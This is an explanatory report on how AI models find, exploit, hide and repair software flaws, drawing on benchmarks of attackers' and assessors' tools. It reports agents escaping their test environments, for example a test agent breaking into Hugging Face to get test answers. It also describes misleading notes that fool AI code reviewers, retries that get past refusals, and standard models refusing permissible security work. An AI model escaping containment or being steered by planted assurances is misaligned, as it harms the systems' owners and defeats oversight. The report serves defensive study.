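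The agents succeeded in about 15% of all attempts, but their success rate varied with the type of flaw. It was nine percentage points higher on authorisation flaws, which let somebody do what only another user should be able to do, than on other flaws. It was about 12 points lower on workflow flaws, and the agents solved none of the flaws that depended on interpreting the meaning of information in context.

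Agents found authorisation flaws more easily than other business-logic flaws. This counts against part of NCC Group's argument about shared blind spots, because its main example, a missing ownership check, is an authorisation flaw. HoF-Bench's results for JavaScript also count against it. On average, eight of the ten models found each authorisation or authentication flaw in JavaScript, but only three found each one in C. The argument fits workflow flaws better, since the correct order of steps is often specific to one business.

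The agents also solved 22 flaws only when they had the source code and five only when they didn't. An attacker who can read an open-source program may therefore find flaws that an assessor working without the code would miss, even if both use the same model.

### Shared training or shared difficulty

Studies of AI-written programs help explain why models share failures, because researchers can trace each failure to a mistake in the code. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, most of the shared failures came from two closely related conditions in the specification. The program had to decide whether three points on a radar screen fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

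Agents from several companies made the mistake, and it appeared in programs in all three languages. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. Changing the agent therefore helped only a little.

The human programmers of the 1980s also tended to fail together on the geometry. They had learned to program in universities, not from the data that language models use, which suggests that the problem itself caused the shared failures. But language models learn from code that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of the same habits.

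Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of combining AI-written programs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems, and the researchers had groups of three or five programs vote on each answer. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent programs would have achieved.

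Groups of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95, so the groups got 44% of the possible improvement. Groups from a single model got less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake, so counting shared failures can make programs look more different than they are.

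One study argues that difficulty is not the main cause. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree by chance on whether they are right or wrong 82% of the time, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

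If the two models agreed 91% of the time, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions, which suggests that training methods contribute to it. If the same is true of scanners, attackers and assessors will increasingly miss the same flaws as they move to better models.

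That goes well beyond the evidence. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none of the questions involved looking for security flaws. A multiple-choice question may have only one plausible wrong answer, which would make models agree for reasons that don't apply to a search through code. In the Windows tests, the models usually found different flaws.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An assessor who uses one model to triage another's reports should therefore check that the triaging model doesn't accept the other's errors.

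Evidence from software searches is mixed on whether what models learned in training helps them find flaws. When Yang and colleagues restored the names of some programs, agents succeeded more often. The flaws were no easier to find, so the improvement must have come from what the models had learned about those programs. But in the Windows tests, the four models with public training cutoffs were about as likely to find flaws that Microsoft fixed after the cutoff as flaws it fixed before. That estimate is imprecise, and the true rates could differ by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

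In *QuiLL*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on 15 CVEs and noticed that the models often detected the same ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' training data lacked diversity, but the same result would also appear if some of the CVEs were easier to detect.

### Attackers' tools against assessors' tools

None of these studies compares a real attacker's tool with a real assessor's tool. Simecek and colleagues ran ten versions of one scanner, and the seven models in the Windows tests used the same debugger and virtual computers. Real attackers and assessors choose their own harnesses, prompts and budgets, and any of these could make their findings more or less alike.

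The AI models in these studies also had more access than many assessors have. Insurers' outside-in scans, for example, can't read the code. Yang and colleagues' tests without source code come closest to those scans, but the agents could still use the running application and received accounts on it where the task required them. These benchmarks don't measure how often two outside-in scanners overlook the same exposed system.

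Researchers could start with an attack tool that criminals have left exposed on the internet. They could run it and an assessor's scanner over the same systems and count the flaws that only the attack tool finds. The test would need flaws that are not public and that people found without AI, or it would repeat the selection problem in HoF-Bench. Researchers would also have to guess how many passes a criminal makes, which strongly affects the result.

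Insurers could do a cruder version with records they already hold. For each break-in that led to a claim, an insurer could look up which flaw the attacker used and whether its last scan before the break-in had flagged it. If the scans missed most of these flaws, either the attackers' tools are finding flaws that the insurer's tool can't, or the flaws appeared after the scans. The scan dates would help to tell these apart. The method would leave out attacks that failed or went unnoticed, but it would measure how often the insurer's scans catch the flaws that lead to claims, which is the overlap that matters to the insurer.

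## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other's tools

The benchmarks so far compared tools whose users did not adapt to each other. In practice, attackers can study assessors' tools and adjust their methods, and defenders can alter their software to make an attacker's scanner do useless work.

### Rehearsing against the assessor's tool

An attacker who runs an AI scanner on a target finds some of its flaws. If the assessor uses the same scanner, the attacker also learns which of those flaws the assessor will probably report. The owner is likely to repair those, so the attacker can concentrate on the others.

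In the earlier invented system with 100 flaws, one pass of the assessor's tool finds each of 50 flaws with probability 0.9 and each of the other 50 with probability 0.1. Suppose an attacker has found half of each group with an unrelated tool and wants a flaw that will still be open after the assessor's next scan. A flaw picked at random has a 50% chance of surviving that scan. If the attacker first runs the assessor's tool once and discards everything it reports, about 25 of these 50 flaws remain, with an average survival chance of 82%. Four passes raise the chance to 90%, even though the attacker has found no new flaws.

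Rehearsal is more useful to attackers when they write what the tool will examine. The author of a piece of malware (harmful software) can revise it until the tool stops reporting it, whereas an attacker can't make a flaw in someone else's program less noticeable.

Criminals have paid for years to test their malware against defensive tools. From at least 2009 until 2016, hackers used a service called Scan4you to check whether antivirus products would detect their malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware there that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, connected Scan4you directly to the Citadel toolkit. In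 *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2018), an official says the service's operator, Ruslans Bondars, helped hackers "test and improve" their malware.

Legitimate scanning services also let people check files, but they share the files with antivirus makers, so a criminal who tested malware there would be giving it to those companies. Scan4you's selling point was its promise to keep uploads secret.

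The trade continued after Bondars's arrest. In May 2025 American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four web domains offering services that included such tests and crypting, which disguises malware from antivirus programs. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, 2025) describes how investigators made undercover purchases and linked the services to ransomware groups. The Record reported that Dutch police described one platform, AVCheck, as among the largest of its kind.

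If an assessor's scanner uses an open-weight model, an attacker can run the same model privately, testing and revising code against it as often as necessary. Attackers have less secrecy with hosted models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google monitor their models for abuse, although the companies' own reports show that users get past the protections.

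Rehearsal is less reliable against an AI scanner than against an antivirus program, because the scanner's results vary between passes. If a scanner flags some code on one pass in five, the code has an 80% chance of getting through a single rehearsal. An assessor who makes five passes would still have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of flagging it. The attacker can rehearse more times, but also has to guess the assessor's harness and prompts, which the assessor can change. The law-enforcement cases all concern antivirus products, so the claim that criminals will treat AI scanners the same way is an inference.

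### Misleading AI reviewers

Programs contain a lot of text that has no effect when they run, such as comments and the names programmers choose. Rule-based scanners mostly ignore this text, but language models read it, so an attacker can write code, or the text around it, in a way that makes a flaw look safe.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how easily false information sways an AI reviewer. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a flawed function and its repaired version. Eleven configurations of models from four vendors made 16,572 reviews. The researchers varied only the accompanying notes, which looked like the output of an analysis tool. Some notes were true, some falsely described a missing safety check as present, and some falsely described an existing check as missing.

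Notes falsely saying that a check was present lowered models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The drop was 11 points for one model and 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. Notes falsely saying that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. They were much less likely to look when a note said the check was there. True notes raised accuracy by only two points, which could have been chance.

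A checklist can also make an AI reviewer too ready to call code safe. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, one model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without a checklist, but only five or six with one. It also called more functions safe after working through the checklist.

The main experiment measures misplaced trust, since the false notes came from the researchers and each model saw only one function at a time. Liu and Gao summarise conflicting results on deliberate deception. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI review systems by repeatedly refining the information that accompanied a code change, though their cruder attempts could backfire by making the reviewer suspicious. Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. The repeated refinement, which is a form of rehearsal, may explain part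 of the difference.

Misleading code can also work on models that its author never tested. *Acoda* (2026) describes a way for software owners to stop AI tools from analysing their code. The altered code succeeded about 70% of the time against Gemma 3, a small model, and typically 40% to 60% of the time against larger ones such as Llama 3.3. These figures count refusals to analyse the code as well as wrong analyses. An assessor would notice a refusal, so the rate of unnoticed errors is lower.

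Ghanem warns that anything the builder, defender and tester of a system have in common is also a shared target for attack. An attacker who hides a flaw already knows where it is, so the assessor is no longer protected by the attacker's tool missing the same flaws. If several assessors use related models, one piece of misleading code may get past all of them. If that code is in a component that many insured companies use, the insurer could face many claims at once.

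An assessor can't judge from a scanner's accuracy how easily attackers could mislead it. *SoK* (2025) tested six language models and a smaller specialised model on code altered to mislead them, and found that their resistance had no clear relation to how well they detected flaws in ordinary code. Some models also change their verdicts after edits that aren't meant to deceive them. Ghanem cites a test in which trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's answer in about one in six cases, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

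Telling a model to be sceptical does not reliably solve the problem. The best instruction Liu and Gao tried worked on their first set of functions but failed on new ones. They had more success when they used a separate request to have the model check each note against the code, then showed the reviewer which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and a second model's by about half as much, though the second gain was not statistically significant. An assessor who gives a tool's "no problem here" to an AI reviewer should therefore check that statement first, even though warnings usually get more attention.

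### Decoys that use up an attacker's budget

Defenders can take advantage of another weakness of AI scanners, the time they take to check possible flaws. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws. Checking a possible flaw took 11.1 times as long as proposing one. In an average run the model proposed 32 flaws, began to check 24 and stopped checking about 15 of those without reaching a conclusion. The ratio comes from one model and is probably somewhat high, because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking.

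How many real flaws an agent finds therefore depends on which suspected flaws it uses its budget to investigate. Zhang and colleagues built RedHerring, a system that adds decoys to a program. A decoy is harmless code that resembles a real flaw from the past, but no input can trigger it. The program's owner keeps a secret that quickly proves that a decoy can't be triggered. To prove this without the secret, an agent would have to solve a mathematical problem of the kind that protects encrypted messages. The owner can add decoys without knowing where the real flaws are, or whether there are any.

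The researchers tested RedHerring on 70 vulnerable versions of programs from 33 open-source projects. Five open-weight models searched each one twice, once in its original form and once with five decoys added. Each search was limited to three hours and 300 rounds. A flaw counted only if the agent supplied an input that crashed the program.

With decoys present, the models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer flaws. GLM-5.3 had the smallest drop and Qwen3.8-Flash the largest. Between 31% and 52% of the text that the models generated was about the decoys, and the models that generated more of this text also had larger drops. The researchers then added code that did not look dangerous. Qwen3.8-Flash put a lot of effort into reading it but found nearly as many flaws as before, because nothing in the added code looked like a flaw that needed checking.

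An attacker may learn that a program contains decoys, so Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-Flash with an advance warning. Even when warned, it found 37.2% fewer flaws in programs with decoys than in programs without them. The warning reduced the time it spent on decoys, but it also made the model find fewer flaws in the original programs, presumably because it became suspicious of real ones. In one run without the warning, the model guessed that a piece of code was a decoy, yet kept returning to it and submitted five test inputs, none of which caused a crash.

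These results probably overstate how well decoys protect against a determined attacker. Each test ran only once. The tests left out Claude and GPT models because their safeguards blocked the task, and the rules barred agents from using fuzzers, which decoys might not affect. Attackers can also spend more. If decoys absorb 40% of an agent's effort, a budget two thirds larger restores the original effort on real code. Decoys would also give little protection against an attacker who starts from a published fix.

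A 60% fall in the number of flaws an agent finds reduces successful break-ins by less than 60%, since one flaw can be enough. Suppose an agent finds flaws independently of one another and averages five per search. If decoys cut that average to two, the agent will still find at least one flaw in about 86% of searches. If they instead cut the average from one to 0.4, its chance of finding any falls from about 63% to 33%. Decoys are therefore most useful in software that already has few flaws.

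The decoys place a modest direct burden on the owner. Preparing them for all 70 instances took 30 hours, and adding them took about 69 minutes per instance. The programs ran less than 1% slower and passed their existing tests, but their source code grew by 13.8%, which adds maintenance work.

Decoys may also mislead the owner's assessors, though Zhang and colleagues tested only simulated attackers. An auditor whose AI scanner reads the source code would face the same choices as an attacker. The auditor could spend its budget on the decoys, skip code that resembles them and perhaps miss real flaws, or report the decoys as flaws without proof. The owner would get a less thorough audit or more false alarms, and an insurer that relied on the report might charge more because of flaws that don't exist.

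The owner could avoid this by giving the auditor the secret proof for each decoy. The auditor could then quickly confirm that the code is harmless and leave it out of the scan. But each extra copy of a proof could leak, and an attacker who obtained it could skip the decoy too. The auditor would also have to check the proofs rather than rely on a list of decoys, because an owner could list a real flaw as a decoy. Liu and Gao's results suggest that an AI reviewer might well accept the owner's claim that the flaw was harmless.

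Sharing proofs is hardest for open-source projects, where anyone can contribute and the maintainers can't share a secret with every contributor. Outsiders who scan the code to help would waste effort on decoys and might send more false reports to maintainers who already have too many. The method suits a company that publishes its code but maintains it alone.

Insurers scan systems from outside, so they can't see decoys in source code. But Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier systems, CHeaT and Mantis, that put decoys in live network services to stall AI attackers. An insurer's scanner might classify a fake weak server as real and lower the owner's rating.

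### Teaching agents to attack in order to defend

Attackers can often buy or download the tools that assessors use, but assessors seldom have the tools that attackers use. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders should build such tools themselves.

They argue that because skilled hackers were scarce, attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same generic attack on everyone. AI agents make it affordable to tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets, even if most attempts fail. For example, if an attempt costs $5 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker profits if successes are worth more than $5,000 on average.

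Developers try to prevent misuse of their models by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse harmful requests and blocking suspicious output. Zhuo and colleagues argue that none of these measures stops anyone who can run and retrain an open-weight model. They also think searching for flaws is too narrow a defence, because it doesn't show how an attack would unfold or which flaws attackers are likely to use. An agent that attacks a copy of the system could show both, which could help maintainers with long queues of reports decide what to fix first.

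Zhuo and colleagues propose three safeguards. Developers would measure the ability of each version of an agent and restrict its release accordingly. The agent would work only in isolated copies of real systems, with a log of every action. Developers would use its findings to make patches, tests and separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release those to the public instead of the attacking agent.

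Happe and colleagues object that agents of this kind spread hacking skills and favour attackers in the short term, even if defenders benefit later. People with little training can now use or build these agents. An agent can also become more dangerous after its release, because users can connect it to a stronger model. Happe and Cito's testing harness, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. Researchers often justify publishing an attack tool by saying that it is too weak to do harm, but that may stop being true within months. They also cannot follow the usual practice of warning the software maker first, because an agent does not target one particular flaw.

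Zhuo and colleagues also address the doubt that criminals would want tools that fail so often. They point out that early phishing kits were unreliable, yet criminals still made money from them. Happe and colleagues found that AI companies' abuse reports mostly describe attackers using models to speed up familiar work, and rarely to invent new attacks. But they also cite JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026, as the first documented case in which a language model carried out every step.

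Recent events count against the proposed isolation. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was trying to get the answers to the test it was taking, and Happe and colleagues describe a similar escape by an Anthropic agent. Releasing only the patches doesn't keep the flaws completely secret either, since attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw.

The case for training special attack agents has changed since Zhuo and colleagues published it in February 2026, when they thought AI agents might not routinely find zero-days. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands, although the company had not trained it specifically for hacking. Refusing to build attack agents therefore wouldn't prevent AI from gaining these abilities, because they can come with general skill at programming. Defenders may also not need a specially trained attack agent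 if they can use a strong general model.

Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models because defenders can inspect and use them freely, but for models with offensive abilities they recommend closed weights and identity checks on customers. Such controls can also shut out defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in to its own systems, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

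## Who gets the stronger models first

Hugging Face's trouble with Opus is common. An attacker and an assessor may have different tools even if they start from the same model, because the developer's safeguards, the harness and the budget all affect what a scanner finds. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that tests of a model alone understate the danger for this reason.

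Safeguards can greatly change what a user gets from the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* compares responses to a request for an exploit against a known flaw in React, a popular package for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered defensive help, such as a program that checks which version a site runs. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

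A later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal evaluation, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Most of that gap is probably due to the standard model refusing requests it could complete, and penetration testers without OpenAI's approval get the same refusals as criminals.

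Budgets differ too, and open-weight models make them go further. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

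Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. On a simulated company network, DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the strongest model of its time. But on tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

### Vetting the first users

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected defenders first, and to everyone else later or with stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose the organisations itself when it started Project Glasswing. Its later OSS Scanner reaches more people by giving maintainers the findings but not access to the model.

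OpenAI takes applications through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak. It considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, how risky it is and whether their work would strengthen security more widely. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals must also meet requirements for identity verification, account security and hardware security keys, which are small devices that prove a login is genuine. The keys presumably matter because a thief who took over a vetted account would get the less restricted model.

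In August 2026 OpenAI divided its security project Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Security teams use blue for people who defend a system and red for people who imitate its attackers. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

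In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Keeping models within such limits became a pressing concern after OpenAI's test agent broke into Hugging Face in July.

Vetting users of the stronger models can't keep criminals from using the ordinary versions. Booz Allen notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude.

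### Organisations without access

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. A week later, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services.

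Access alone would do little for many of these organisations. A hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it benefits more when those companies use a strong model and its own staff install the patches. A scanner would help the hospital find mistakes in its own setup, which no software maker will look for, but somebody has to run it and act on the results. Training and support may therefore help a small hospital more than the model would.

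### How long the head start lasts

The advantage of early access shrinks when attackers can download a model of similar ability. UK AISI and the research group Epoch AI have both estimated how long it takes for such a model to become available.

UK AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Epoch AI combines many security benchmarks into one score. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on that index, with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. UK AISI's latest comparison, from December, is *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

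| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Epoch AI, many benchmarks | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
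| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | UK AISI, three newer simulated networks | About 5 months |

UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. It now thinks the lag has broadly held since July, when it was four to seven months. Epoch AI's figure is a little longer, partly because Epoch AI counts back from the date of the comparison, while UK AISI counts the time between the models' releases.

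Neither estimate is precise. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to them. Its July networks also had no active defenders. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the newer networks.

Open-weight models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on a general index in December.

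The lag can stay the same while the danger grows. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. K3 scored about the same, 33.3%, on a test run by its maker, Moonshot. Its successor scored 81% on Moonshot's test three months later.

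### The head start against repair times

Defenders gain little from their head start on a flaw that is still open when attackers get an equal model. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a closed model comes out, and the software's maker takes 90 days to release a fix. Companies then install fixes at the pace that Moody's measured, with the median company taking 87 days to deal with half of its flaws. A company that keeps up this pace will still have a little over a third of such flaws open if an equal open-weight model arrives seven months after the closed one, and more than three quarters if it arrives after four months.

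The real situation is probably worse, because Moody's counted only flaws that attackers were known to exploit, which companies have the most reason to fix, and because the last flaws on a list usually take longer to fix than the first. But an attacker with an equal model won't find every flaw that the defenders found.

Glasswing's partners got their model in April. By November, anyone could download a model that matched its June successor in UK AISI's tests. By then, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had separately reported to open-source projects had a known patch, though the partners may have fixed their own products faster.

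Attackers also don't need a model as strong as the defenders' to exploit a flaw that a published fix reveals, since the GLM 5.3 that Ament and colleagues tested on Firefox was less capable than the closed models of the previous spring. A head start in finding flaws therefore protects defenders less once their fixes are public but not yet installed.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to limit what attackers could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

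The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, presumably because much of a model's skill at exploiting flaws comes from general programming skill. Attackers could also download a rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, so one developer's restraint does little unless others do the same.

Users can often train refusals out of an open-weight model, but replacing missing knowledge takes some effort. This may slow down less skilled criminals, as well as defenders who use the model to test their own systems.

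### Does restriction work?

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that progress in open-weight models had made the question of who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just issued a joint warning, and Uren took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought governments could confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

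Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. They judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different tasks. In HoF-Bench, even inexpensive models recovered many published flaws once they had the right files. This supports the view that restriction is pointless, since an attacker who knows roughly where to look can use almost any recent model. But in the Windows tests, which gave no hints, the strongest model found 29 times as many flaws as the weakest. Restricting the strongest models should therefore make it harder for attackers to discover unknown flaws in large programs. It does much less once attackers have learned where to look from a rumour, a public notice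 or a fix.

Safeguards on open-weight models are a weak substitute for restricting access. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from UK AISI, but trying again a few times got past the refusals.

The flaws disclosed in October, including PHP2Shell, made some supporters of open-weight models less sure of their position. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that AI's cyber risks started to materialise that month. Lambert also thought the reported strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", because more people were helping to repair the internet.

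### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. A weakness in a cryptographic method is harder to repair than a software flaw because every program that uses the method may have to switch to another one.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improved on an existing attack against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use.

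On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

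The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The new standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the older methods' weaknesses. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of American national security systems to speed up the change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

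*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust a method because it has survived years of attempts to break it. Goldwasser also argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have an interest in continuing the work, cite the argument in their statement.

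But the argument relies on open scrutiny, and outsiders can't check findings that the companies withhold. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July findings, explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A modest speed-up of an attack, like the one on AES, needs a formal proof and experts who can judge whether it proves the right thing. For the December findings, the public has neither code nor proof. Anthropic publishes hashes of its software findings so that people can later confirm them, but the joint statement includes nothing similar.

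If open-weight models trail the unreleased ones by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured for released models, attackers could get models able to find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027. The unreleased models may be further ahead, which would give everyone more time, but the companies made their discoveries some time before announcing them, which would leave less. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish moving their own systems in time, but organisations that still need several years would not.

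## Attack and repair compared in controlled tests

Getting a strong model before attackers do helps defenders more if the model repairs flaws as well as it exploits them. Researchers can test this by having the same AI system exploit a flaw and, separately, repair it. A gap between the scores then can't be due to a better model or an easier flaw on one side.

The gap between attack and repair scores still depends on what counts as success. An attack succeeds if a single input makes the program do something it shouldn't. For a repair, the test's designers must choose how many attacks it has to withstand and how much of the program has to keep working. Stricter rules lower the repair score for the same model, so a system that succeeds at 80% of attacks and 60% of repairs is 20 points better at attacking only under that test's rules. The scores are more useful for seeing whether the gap changes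 or reverses between systems or kinds of flaw when the rules stay the same. Most such tests also describe the flaw to the system, which leaves out the work of finding it, and none covers installing the repair, which is usually the slowest step.

### Unpublished and published flaws

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, ran paired tests on three collections of flaws. The first covers five software environments whose flaws had no published description or fix. Four contain flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a protocol variant that they built for the test.

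Secrecy matters because a model may have seen a published flaw's fix in training. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' repairs on an existing public benchmark with the developers' fixes and found that about a quarter were very similar. Some agents may have arrived at the same fix independently, but the share is large enough to make scores on published flaws hard to trust.

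In the five unpublished environments, each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to preserve the program's normal functions. The table gives averages over up to seven AI systems.

| Environment | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
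| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack scored higher than repair in three environments and lower in two. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair. The average gap of 0.164 in favour of attack means little, because the researchers chose software they knew well and five other programs could have given a different average.

Three of the seven systems scored higher on repair than on attack, and all three scored below 0.14 on attack. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 on attack and 0.217 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. Their repair scores were similar, so GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent leaning towards defence comes from its low attack score, which OpenAI's safeguards may partly explain. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score, 0.315, and came close to Opus 5 on attack with 0.593.

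The second collection tested cryptography, using challenges based on public flaws and others that the researchers constructed. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in both of its environments, by 0.596 and 0.204. On one group of flaws involving weak cryptographic methods, six systems averaged 0.750 for repair and zero for attack, probably because a programmer can replace a weak method with a standard one without knowing how to break the weak one.

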